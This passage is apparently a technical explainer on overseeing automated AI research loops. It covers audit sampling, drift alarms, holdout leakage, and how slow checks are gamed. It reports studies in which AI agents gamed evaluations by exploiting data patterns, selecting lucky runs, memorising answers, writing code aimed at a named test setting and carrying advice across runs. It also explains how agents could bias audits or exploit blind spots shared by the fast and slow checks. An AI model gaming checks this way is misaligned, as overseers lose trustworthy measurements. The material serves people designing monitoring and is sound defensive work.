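average gap of *N* candidates = (1/*N*) × Σ gap*ᵢ*/π*ᵢ*,

where the sum covers the checked candidates.

Suppose 20 of the team's 200 promotions were large jumps with an average gap of 6 points, and the other 180 had an average gap of 1.7, so the true average is 2.13. If the team checks five candidates from each group, the plain average of the ten gaps is about 3.85, which looks like serious drift. The team can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each gap by the inverse of its chance of being checked. That chance was 5/20 for a large jump and 5/180 for any other promotion, so the weights are 4 and 36. The weighted average is (5 × 6 × 4 + 5 × 1.7 × 36)/200, or 2.13.

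Weighting can reduce precision. If the jumps are no different from the rest, these ten weighted checks are only about as precise as six random ones. The probabilities can depend on anything the owner knows before a check, including earlier results, but not on that check's result. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses such weights to estimate what share of a company's reported money is misstated, with an interval that stays valid as the auditors keep sampling.

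Weighting can't correct for candidates that had no chance of being checked. If the team checks only large jumps, π is zero for everything else, and the checks can't reveal a flaw that raises scores a little at a time. Some checks therefore have to remain random, with every promotion eligible. A few should also go to discarded candidates, which can include good work such as Smith's best one-shot DNA program.

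Rules based on fast signals also tend to fail when those signals are wrong, which is when the owner most needs the check. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies language models as judges, reports that such rules wasted checks or failed to react when the fast judge was biased. Its own trigger, based on accumulated evidence of drift, only matched a fixed audit budget on the faintest drift. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* considers two monitors that take fewer resources than audits. One tracks the offline scores, and the other uses the experiments that the system runs on less promising changes. The paper concludes that neither can replace audits of the changes that the system releases without an experiment.

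A simple arrangement is to feed only the random checks into CUSUM and use the targeted ones to look for faults. Random checks also discourage gaming, which has its own section.

### What the hypothetical team can detect

The table applies these results to the team, assuming one random check of a promoted candidate each week and a CUSUM threshold of *h* = 3. The CUSUM rows are averages.

| Goal | Checks | Candidates scored meanwhile | Cost of the checks |
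|---|---|---|---|
| Find a false promotion if 30% are false (96% chance) | 9 | 9,000 | $18,000 |
| Find a false promotion if 5% are false (95% chance) | 59 | 59,000 | $118,000 |
| Measure the average gap to within 0.5 points | 24 | 24,000 | $48,000 |
| Notice a rise of 0.6 points | 17 | 17,000 | $34,000 |
| Notice a rise of 1.25 points | 6.4 | 6,400 | $12,800 |
| Notice a rise of 2.5 points | 2.7 | 2,700 | $5,400 |

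Ten weeks are therefore enough to find a common fault or a rise of more than a point, but not to show that false promotions are rare. If the team makes every second check targeted, each row takes twice as many weeks, and the loop scores twice as many candidates in that time.

A loop with fewer promotions needs a higher audit rate to collect the same number of checks. A loop that promotes one candidate a week would have to check every promotion to match this table. The section on how to divide a budget covers when the extra checks are worth running.

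### Responding to an alarm

An alarm justifies suspending promotions while the owner repeats the measurement. Selection on noise has probably inflated the gaps that triggered the alarm, but new random checks don't have this bias. The owner should also rerun the slow check on an old candidate with a known result, since the slow check itself may have changed. For example, a new version of a judge model can shift every score. *Who Drifted* uses human labels as a fixed reference to determine whether the system or its judge has changed.

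If the rise is real, the next task is to find its cause, using the traces described in the section on why the fast score drifts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of an exploit to when a growing gap and visible shortcuts in the high-scoring outputs appear together. An owner can do the same by reading the top candidates from just before and just after the rise. Known cases help show whether the slow check can separate real gains from false ones. He et al. applied 12 published improvements and eight edits designed to raise only the fast score. On average, the published improvements kept 93% of their gain on the hidden benchmarks, while the score-only edits kept 11%.

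Next, the owner rolls back the promotions that the fault affected. The last time *C* was zero is a rough estimate of when the fault began. In the textbook's example, this estimate would be the second observation, but the change came at the eighth, so the owner would have rolled back some good work. Later candidates often descend from a bad promotion, so the owner has to retest those candidates without the faulty edit or discard them.

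He and colleagues measured the value of rolling back on a separate set of benchmarks that the loop never used. Without rollback, 41% of the gain in the fast score carried over to this set. Rolling back after alarms raised the share to 62% but reduced the fast-score gain by about 5%. The agent still kept proposing the same few kinds of edit, mostly small changes to learning rates and similar settings on one task. Making the agent vary its proposals, without any audits, raised the share to 67%, and combining varied proposals with rollback after alarms raised it to 74%. A loop that restarts with the same validator and the same kinds of proposal will probably drift again, so the owner should fix whatever caused the alarm before restarting it.

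Restarting CUSUM with *C* at *h*/2 instead of zero helps it detect a failed repair sooner. For the textbook's chart with *h* = 5, this cuts the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.4, and shortens the interval between false alarms only from 465 checks to 430.

The repair can also make the reserved examples unfit for further slow checks. If the owner studied them to see what the fast validator had missed, and changed it to catch those cases, the two tests will agree on those examples even if the repair fails elsewhere. The owner then needs a new reserve, such as a set nobody has opened, like the extra benchmarks in He and colleagues' experiment, or data collected after the repair, as in Shin's study. The owner has to measure the baseline gap again on the new reserve before resuming CUSUM.

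## How repeated use of a slow check leaks information into the search

Using scores from a reserve can make it less reliable for later checks, even if nobody looks at the examples. If each slow-check result influences the next candidate, the reserve acts like training data, and later candidates may fit its particular examples instead of the goal. Statisticians call it **adaptive data analysis** when an analyst chooses each question about a dataset after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

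Adaptive choice breaks the usual calculation of how far luck can mislead. Suppose the owner fixes a list of *N* candidates before anyone opens a reserve of *n* examples. With probability 1 − δ, every candidate's accuracy on the reserve is then within

√(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*))

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 candidates, 5,000 examples and δ = 5%, this margin is 3.3 points, and for a million candidates it is only 4.2. But the formula assumes that the list would be the same whatever the reserve contained, which isn't true once results influence the next candidate.

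### Combining lucky guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The test consists of *n* yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the attacker knows nothing about the subject:

1. Submit *k* sets of random answers and note the score of each.
2. Throw away the sets that scored below 50%.
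3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the remaining sets.

Each remaining set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), but the attacker is still right only half the time on new questions.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 questions. With that many, a normal approximation gives a final score of about 57% after 400 submissions. Picking the best of the 400 random sets would give about 52%, so combining the feedback raises the score about three times as far above chance. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the proof still holds when the leaderboard rounds to the nearest 1.6 points.

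Ordinary research methods can have an effect similar to that of submitting random answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 reserved ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier in which the 500 most strongly correlated attributes voted on each example. It was right on more than 63% of the reserved examples, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. A research loop runs a similar risk if it keeps every small edit that raises its score on the reserved tests and combines those edits in one program.

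### The worst case in theory

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied how many adaptive questions a reserve can answer accurately. If the owner collects fresh examples for each question, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. Adding random noise to each answer instead requires far fewer examples. For a given accuracy, *n* examples then support roughly *n*² questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

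The noise works through differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. A method of answering is differentially private if changing any single example barely alters the probability of any answer. An analyst who sees only such answers learns little about individual examples, so can't fit a candidate to them.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no method with a practical running time can accurately answer many more than *n*³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about *n*², which matches what adding noise achieves. In the proofs, an analyst works out almost the whole reserve from the answers, one example at a time, and then asks a question for which those examples are badly unrepresentative.

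This analyst knows the true distribution of the data and asks questions designed to expose the reserve. The proofs also assume that standard cryptography is secure and that each example has many attributes. For 5,000 examples, *n*² is 25 million, far more slow checks than a loop is likely to run, although the omitted constants could lower that figure considerably. In practice, returning exact scores without protection becomes dangerous after far fewer checks.

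### Three ways to answer with less information

The limits above apply to methods that answer every question. The following defences go further by telling the search less.

**Thresholdout**, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, reveals a score from the reserve only when it differs clearly from the training score:

1. Set a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of reserve scores to reveal.
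2. Measure each candidate on the training data and on the reserve.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus a small random amount, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the reserve score plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

In a research loop, the fast score can replace the training score if both tests measure the same quantity. The search then receives the slow-check result only when the gap between the two scores is large. Until the budget runs out, the theorem guarantees with high probability that every answer is close to the true value. The number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of large gaps stays well below *n*².

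The theorem's guarantee requires about 36 million reserved examples for 50 questions, a budget of seven and answers within 5 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say the constants behind this figure are not meant for direct use. In their experiment with random labels, they used less noise and only 10,000 reserved examples, and Thresholdout still stopped the analyst from overfitting. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes did predict the label.

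**The Ladder**, Blum and Hardt's own defence, reports only clear improvements:

1. Compare the new candidate's score on the reserve with the best score reported so far.
2. If the new score is better by at least a fixed step, report it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

The Ladder does not reveal how far a failed candidate fell short. It accepts any number of submissions, and its error grows extremely slowly with that number. However, its guarantee is loose for small reserves. With 5,000 examples and 50 submissions, the theorem allows the reported best to be wrong by about 18 points, even with the most favourable step. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of 1 point requires about a million examples.

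Blum and Hardt also give a version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the old best. Their attack misled this version no more than would be expected from picking the best of *k* random sets. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it changed the ranking only slightly. That competition had little overfitting, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder protects a ranking from overfitting.

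The Ladder has two known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who tries one attribute at a time, keeps the one that makes the reported score jump, and repeats with the rest. After ten rounds, the attacker has ten attributes that match the reserve purely by chance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* points out that a competitor with a new account for each submission has no previous best, so the Ladder reports every score. Parallel research agents create the same problem if each has its own record of the best score, so the owner should keep one record for the whole search.

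**A one-bit answer** reveals even less information. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told the search only whether each candidate had improved on the best so far. The owner sets limits in advance on the number of queries and the number of improvements, and stops when the search reaches either limit.

| Defence | What the search receives | What the theory guarantees | How many queries |
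|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | The training or fast score, or a noisy reserve score if the gap is large | Every answer is close to the truth | Exponentially many in *n*, if few gaps are large |
| Ladder | A rounded score after a clear improvement, otherwise the old best | The reported best is close to the true best | No fixed limit, but the error grows slowly |
| One-bit answer | "Improved" or "not improved" | The measured score of each new best is close to its true score | A number fixed in advance |

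Limiting the number of submissions reduces leakage under any of these methods. The section on how slow checks are gamed discusses such limits in Anthropic's April 2026 study.

### Why one bit is safer than a score

The guarantee for one-bit answers comes from counting the candidates the search could have reached. Suppose the owner allows 50 queries and seven improvements. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, so there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers by the seventh improvement. If the training data and random seeds are fixed, each sequence leads to one particular candidate. The search could therefore have reached at most 14 million candidates, and the formula for a fixed list applies again.

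With 5,000 examples, Bertran and colleagues get a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The margins don't cover the candidates that failed to improve.

The same calculation shows how quickly protection weakens as the owner reveals more. The next table gives the margin for a reserve of 5,000 examples, again with 95% probability:

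| What the search learns | Possible sequences of answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before a single final check | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 50 one-bit answers, at most seven of them "improved" | 14 million | 4.7 points |
| 50 one-bit answers, without that limit | About 10¹⁵ | 6.2 points |
| 50 exact scores | About 10¹⁸⁵ | 21 points |
| Which of the 5,000 examples one candidate got wrong | About 10¹⁵⁰⁵ | 59 points |

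These margins are upper limits, and typical errors are much smaller. Blum and Hardt's attack would gain only about 2 points from 50 exact scores on this reserve. But an owner who reveals exact scores has to assume that the search behaves reasonably, whereas one-bit answers give a fairly useful guarantee for any search.

Longer runs need larger reserves. If the reserve held 5,000 examples, a run like Karpathy's, with 700 experiments and 20 improvements, would have a margin of 9.6 points at its last improvement. Halving a margin takes four times as many examples.

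### Research agents with one-bit feedback

Less feedback could make the search worse, so Bertran and colleagues compared one-bit answers with exact scores on eight datasets. The tasks were to predict income from census data, classify synthetic gene measurements, judge the sentiment of film reviews, recognise objects in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, generate images, predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and model text.

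The set-up resembled autoresearch, with Claude Opus as the agent. The agent received feedback from a validation set it couldn't read. The researchers also kept a holdout set that never influenced the agent, so they could measure any overfitting directly.

Over three runs of each kind, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those with exact scores on all eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between approaches with large differences between them, so "better" or "not better" is enough. One-bit feedback might hurt performance more late in a long search, when the remaining improvements are small.

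The margin formula works for any score between 0 and 1, but for accuracy, a sharper calculation gives a narrower margin when accuracy is far from 50%. On CIFAR-10, where the final model was right about 94% of the time, the margin shrank from 4.7 points to 2.5. Across the five classification tasks, the sharper margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0 to 1.9 points. On some tasks, the accuracy ranges given by these margins didn't overlap for early and late models, so the agents had made real progress and not just fitted the validation set.

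### Reproducing a model from a short description

Bertran and colleagues also tested for overfitting by limiting how much information could leave the search. After one agent had searched using exact scores, a second agent summarised its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A third agent then trained a new model using only this summary, the training data and some starter code. If the first agent's success depended on quirks of the validation set, 32 tokens should be too few to pass them on.

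In one case, the first agent built a language model with about 30 non-default choices. Five fresh agents matched it from a 16-token summary, but not from an 8-token one, which left out details such as the batch size.

Across all eight datasets, the first agents' searches produced 41 successive best models. With 32-token summaries, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original score for 38 of them. The three failures were on the image-recognition tasks.

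This success rate is less impressive for two of the datasets. Agents with an empty summary reached 91.1% on the film reviews and 79.2% on the census data, while the best models in the one-bit runs reached 94.3% and 81.9%. Those differences are within 5%, so an agent that ignored its summary would probably have passed too. The gene data are better evidence because agents with an empty summary reached only 61.8%, compared with about 75% for the best models.

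The 32-token limit also gives only a weak formal guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 points. The guarantee applies to the fresh agent's model, not to the original.

#### Detecting deliberate overfitting

To test whether the method detects overfitting, Bertran and colleagues made some agents overfit. They let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 examples for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The agents soon trained their models on the validation data.

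The researchers called a model overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its holdout score. They flagged a model if its validation score was more than 5% better than that of a fresh agent's model, this time with a 128-token summary:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted models | 38 | 0 |
| Other models | 6 | 58 |

By the rule of three, 38 detections without a miss put the true miss rate below about 8%. That limit assumes the cases are independent, but many of these models came from the same runs. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where overfitting is rarer. If one model in 20 were overfitted, only about 36% of flagged models would be overfitted.

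The test also detects only gross overfitting. The agents could copy validation examples into their training data, which is much easier to detect than gradual adaptation to scores. Under the 10% rule, a model would pass even if its accuracy were overstated by 2 points. Reproduction from a summary is still a useful extra check because it needs another training run but no new reserved data.

#### Assumptions behind the guarantees

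The guarantees apply only if the validation examples are drawn independently from the population the owner cares about. They don't cover later changes in that population or flaws in the score itself. The owner must also fix the limits on queries, improvements or tokens before seeing any results.

Most importantly, the counted answers must be the search's only source of information about the validation set. A language model trained on the test data has another source, which limiting feedback does not remove. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such training explains their results: the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best models, and the fresh agents did worse when their summaries were very short. For ImageNet, they also banned pretrained models, which might have learned from the validation images. They acknowledge that data collected after the language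 model's training cutoff would be a better test.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, apparently with much less damage than the worst-case theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets mostly did better on the new ones too. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

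In 2014, Dwork and colleagues wrote that Kaggle's final scores frequently reveal significant overfitting, citing particular competitions and forum posts. The later study is stronger evidence about the typical case, because people are more likely to write about a competition if its rankings changed drastically in the final scoring.

The lower scores on the new ImageNet test set don't by themselves show leakage, since the new images may have been harder for every model. If researchers had fitted their models to the old images, the newest models should also have lost much of their lead over older ones.

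Researchers have offered several explanations for the limited damage:

- **Short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang argued in 2021 that an expert could rebuild most successful models from a brief description, which leaves little room for quirks of the test set. Bertran and colleagues' experiments support this.
- **Similar models.** Mania and colleagues pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effective number of trials smaller than the trial count.
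- **Many classes.** Feldman and colleagues showed that attacks gain less when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000 classes.
- **Limited use of past results.** Zrnic and Hardt studied analysts who rely mainly on recent results or stay close to their starting point. Such analysts exploit less of the feedback than an attacker would.
- **An informal Ladder.** Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

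These explanations may apply less well to a fast automatic loop, because it can make far more queries than a human team, keep very small gains and respond to every fluctuation in an exact score. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis of automatic tuning by Schneider and colleagues, which found that overfitting to validation scores was common and usually mild, but that the tuned settings were sometimes worse than simple defaults. The risk is greatest when the reserve is small and the expected improvements are no larger than the noise in its scores.

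### Leaks outside the score

Controlling the score doesn't stop information from leaving the reserve by other routes. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes several such routes in a project to recognise songs in live recordings of the band Goose.

The first was the data split. Each row contained a pair of performances, and no row appeared in both the training and test sets. But performance A could be paired with B in training and with C in the test, so the model had trained on half of the test pair. Copies posed a similar risk, because the same show can exist as a studio-quality file, an audience recording and a compressed version, all with different file signatures. Splitting by track is also unsafe, since songs from one night share the same hall, crowd and sound mix. The owner has to keep every version of a performance in the same set, and the whole show if the claim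 is about new shows.

Files computed from the reserve also carry its information. If the project uses test recordings to calculate a normalised feature, or chooses a threshold by its effect on test results, that feature or threshold depends on the test set, even if the original recordings are deleted from the training folder.

After two analysis notebooks failed, the project removed 1,120 derived files, mostly stored audio features or track summaries. Only some of these files contained leaked information. Others came from the second notebook, which had a different problem. Its rule based on 90-second segments mistook composed music for improvisation. The surviving records don't show how many files came from each notebook, so the total can't be used to estimate the extent of the leak.

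The project's integrity checks had passed. One of them recalculated a recorded number from a stored file and compared the two values. They matched because both came from the same contaminated computation. A recalculation is independent evidence only if it starts from data the leak didn't reach.

People also carry information from the slow test into the search. Meiklejohn gives the example of learning from a test that the song "So Ready" is often confused with "Arrow", adding a feature for rhythm and running the test again. The test results shaped the new model even though no test label entered the training data. Dropping awkward recordings after they lower the score, or stopping once the score looks good, has the same effect. So does letting an agent read the test report before it proposes its next candidate. The count of one-bit answers leaves out all of these leaks, and a list of errors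 can reveal far more than 50 such answers.

An agent that keeps memory between runs can carry results from one search into the next. In the study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, Claude Code saved advice for "future runs" that could have done this. A model can also know about the reserve from pretraining, as Wang's test with 2022 share prices showed, so the owner should record the model's version and training cutoff with every check.

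### Keeping a ledger and retiring a reserve

Meiklejohn's rebuilt project keeps a permanent record of which candidate and scoring rules each opened test has seen. The owner of a research loop can extend this into a ledger of every result that leaves the reserve. A hypothetical ledger might begin like this:

| Date | Candidate | What left the reserve | Who received it | What changed as a result | Queries and improvements used |
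|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 412 | "Improved" | The search | It became the champion | 1 of 50, 1 of 7 |
| 9 March | 977 | "Not improved" | The search | The loop discarded it | 2 of 50, 1 of 7 |
| 16 March | 1530 | A list of its errors | An engineer | A new filter for short inputs | Limits no longer apply |

The ledger should identify the exact version of the candidate, the reserve, the scoring code and the model behind the agent. The owner writes the entry before opening the result, so nobody can leave out a disappointing one. The column for changes matters because a result that nobody acts on does no harm. It is hard to be sure that someone who has read a result will ignore it, so doubtful cases should count as changes. Meiklejohn likewise treats ambiguous data as already opened.

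In the example, the list of errors ends the reserve's use as independent evidence for candidate 1530 and for any later candidate that inherits the new filter. Starting a new version of the code, deleting the list or assigning another agent doesn't restore it. Four events should lead the owner to retire a reserve:

1. The search has used up its queries or improvements. Raising the limits after seeing the results invalidates the guarantee.
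2. Someone who can influence the search has seen individual examples, labels or errors from the reserve.
3. The examples, or files computed from them, have turned up in the agent's workspace, its memory or the training data of the model behind it.
4. The champion's lead is clearly smaller on fresh data.

For the fourth test, the owner scores both the champion and the starting program on the old reserve and on a new set. The owner then compares the champion's lead on each set rather than its raw scores, because the new set may be easier or harder. Suppose the champion leads by 6 points on the old reserve and 3.5 on the new one, each with 5,000 examples. If exactly one of the two programs is correct on 15% of the examples, the fall of 2.5 points is more than three standard errors, so the champion's lead on the old reserve was inflated.

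An example is retired only for a particular claim. A recording that helped tune a song recogniser can still be used in an unrelated test of crowd-noise removal, as long as no choice in that test depends on the earlier results. The owner can also use retired examples for debugging or add them to the fast validator.

Dividing the data by role from the start helps because fresh reserves are scarce. One part can be used for checks during the search, each returning one bit, while another stays unused until the owner has fixed the final candidate, the scoring code and the rule for success. The weekly audits from the previous section can use the first part if the only result passed to the search is whether CUSUM has raised an alarm. With 5,000 examples, the margin of error is 3.3 points for 50 such audits with at most two alarms, compared with 1.9 for a single check. If each audit uses new data,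 as a paper-trading period does, its result can still influence the search, but the next audit remains independent of it.

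## How slow checks are gamed

A search games a check when it, or an agent in it, chooses what to submit, when to submit it or in what form because the check exists. Leakage requires no such choice and can happen in a search that does nothing unusual. The agent may not intend to deceive anyone. A useful test is whether it would have submitted the same thing if there were no check.

The simplest way to game a noisy check is to resubmit the same candidate until it scores well by chance. The owner can remove the incentive by recording the average of a candidate's results instead of the best one.

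An agent can also choose which candidates are checked. Suppose that 30 of 100 promotions are false and the agent can recognise half of the false ones. If it withholds those 15, then 15 of the remaining 85 are false, and the estimated false promotion rate will be about 18% instead of 30%. The sample is biased even though each result is correct. The owner can prevent this by drawing the sample at random from all promotions.

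An agent can tune its work to a check it can predict. Gallego's models wrote special code for a sealed setting that the task description had named. Similarly, an agent could save its safest candidates for Fridays if the check always runs then.

Shortcuts that satisfy both the fast and slow tests are harder to prevent, because the slow check appears to confirm the fast score. Anthropic encountered this problem and repeated submission in a study it published in April 2026.

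### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements as a guide. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. The study used two small open models, a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat answers people prefer.

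The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared their findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without different starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost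 three times the human baseline.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore a fast score, even though the test included examples from datasets the models had not trained on.

The agents exploited patterns in the data that revealed answers, selected lucky runs, and obtained some answers without using the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries. The 0.97 may still partly reflect luck from repeated scoring.

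The tests on new tasks suggest that most of the gain was real. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. It relied on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code, so a method can fail to transfer without gaming.

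The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as the agents' "most effective method", but the technical account gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The researchers had also tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, and it gave a weak signal. The trial shows that a good small-scale method failed to carry over at the first attempt, but it provides little evidence about the best one.

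### Why limits on submissions did little

Unlimited scoring made the gaming worse. Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was extreme, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same exploits.

Limiting the number of attempts does little to prevent gaming, partly because the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of that gain. A limit also does little to stop an agent from exploiting a pattern in the data, because the agent has to discover the pattern only once.

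A cap of ten scores also gives the agents little feedback for their search, because they had no correct labels in their workspaces and the score was their only direct measure of success. A loop can work under such a cap only if it has another fast validator to guide it, and the capped score then becomes a slow check.

### Shared blind spots under optimisation

On the mathematics and programming tasks, some of the shortcuts also passed the out-of-distribution test, which used different or harder problems. This is probably because the researchers had assembled both sets of problems in much the same way, so whatever gave away the answers in the first set was also present in the second.

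A search can make a flaw of this kind more common. Suppose that of 100 promoted candidates, 89 are sound, ten have a visible flaw that the slow check catches 95% of the time, and one has a hidden flaw that it never catches. After the check, an average of 0.5 candidates with the visible flaw remain, and so does the one with the hidden flaw. The hidden flaw's share of the flawed candidates has risen from one in 11 to two in three.

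If the hidden flaw also raises the fast score, the loop will favor candidates that have it. If those candidates produce 1.5 times as many successors per round as sound ones, they will grow from about 1% of the candidates to 39% in ten rounds. The measured gap between the two tests may stay the same because both are wrong by the same amount.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training AI agents for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data also make correlated errors, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten independent checks each miss a flaw 30% of the time, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption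 that hides the flaw, they will all miss it at least 5% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, with no experiment, about the safety assessment of very advanced AI, where one mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. They accept that in most fields, later research or real use exposes errors that the first reviewers missed. A research loop benefits from such corrections only if someone keeps following its results after promotion.

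### Gaming by agents that seldom overfit

The exploits seem to contradict the finding by Bertran and colleagues, described in the previous section, that research agents overfit very little even when they receive exact scores. But the two studies gave their agents different opportunities:

| | Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Try a range of approaches and let the metric decide | Raise the PGR, starting from a vague research direction |
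| Feedback | One score or one bit for each trained model | A score for each set of predictions, without limit |
| Access to data | No validation examples in the workspace | Test examples without their labels |
| Flaw available | Chance features of the validation sample | Patterns throughout the data, and routes around the teacher |

Whether a holdout can detect a flaw probably depends most on the kind of flaw. Bertran and colleagues' holdout came from the same distribution as the validation set, so it could expose a model that depended on chance features of one sample, but not one that depended on a pattern present in all the data.

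On most of their tasks, using such a pattern would be legitimate, because the goal was to predict well. In the weak-to-strong study, the student was supposed to learn from a weak teacher or draw on its own abilities, so a method that found the answers another way had failed, however well it scored on fresh examples. Low overfitting means that two scores agree, but both can be high for a method that doesn't do what the study intended.

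Instructions and access to validation examples also affect whether agents game a check. Bertran and colleagues' agents often overfitted once they were told to maximise validation accuracy and could read the validation examples, but the researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Instructions alone don't determine the outcome, since Askarbekuly and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code the same ones and only Codex memorised answers.

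In Anthropic's August study, agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, which removed one way to cheat that had been available in April. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of the methods, although the tasks and the model behind the agents had also changed.

### When the risk of detection deters gaming

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications that also include auditing and environmental monitoring.

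Suppose gaming gains *g* if the owner misses it and costs *L* if the owner catches it, both compared with honest work. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Gaming therefore stops paying when

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 20%.

The probability of detection is the audit rate *a* times λ, the chance that an audit detects the gaming. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) derives the equivalent condition for the audit rate, *a* > *g* / (λ(*g* + *L*)). If deterrence requires a 20% probability of detection and the slow check detects half of all gaming, the owner has to audit more than 40% of submissions. If the check detects less than 20% of gaming, even auditing every submission is not enough. When the fast and slow checks share a blind spot, λ is zero for gaming that exploits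 it, so no penalty deters it.

The hypothetical team audits 5% of its promotions. Even with a perfect slow check, the penalty would have to exceed 19 times the gain to deter gaming. If the team only discards the candidates it catches, each one costs little more than the $2 spent on its fast score, so gaming is still worthwhile at almost any audit rate. Ending the run, or discarding everything since the last clean audit, is a much larger penalty.

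Harsh penalties also fall on honest work when the slow check makes mistakes. If an honest candidate receives the same penalty with probability α, the threshold rises to (*g* + α*L*)/(*g* + *L*). This is always above α, so even a very large penalty can't deter gaming unless the audits catch gaming more often than they wrongly penalize honest work.

#### Searches that respond to penalties

The calculation assumes that both the gain and the loss affect what the search does next. A language-model agent can weigh them if its instructions explain the audits and the penalty, and if it tries to avoid the penalty. One agent in the August study called resubmitting a model "the rational move", so agents sometimes reason about payoffs, but a penalty might not have changed that agent's decision.

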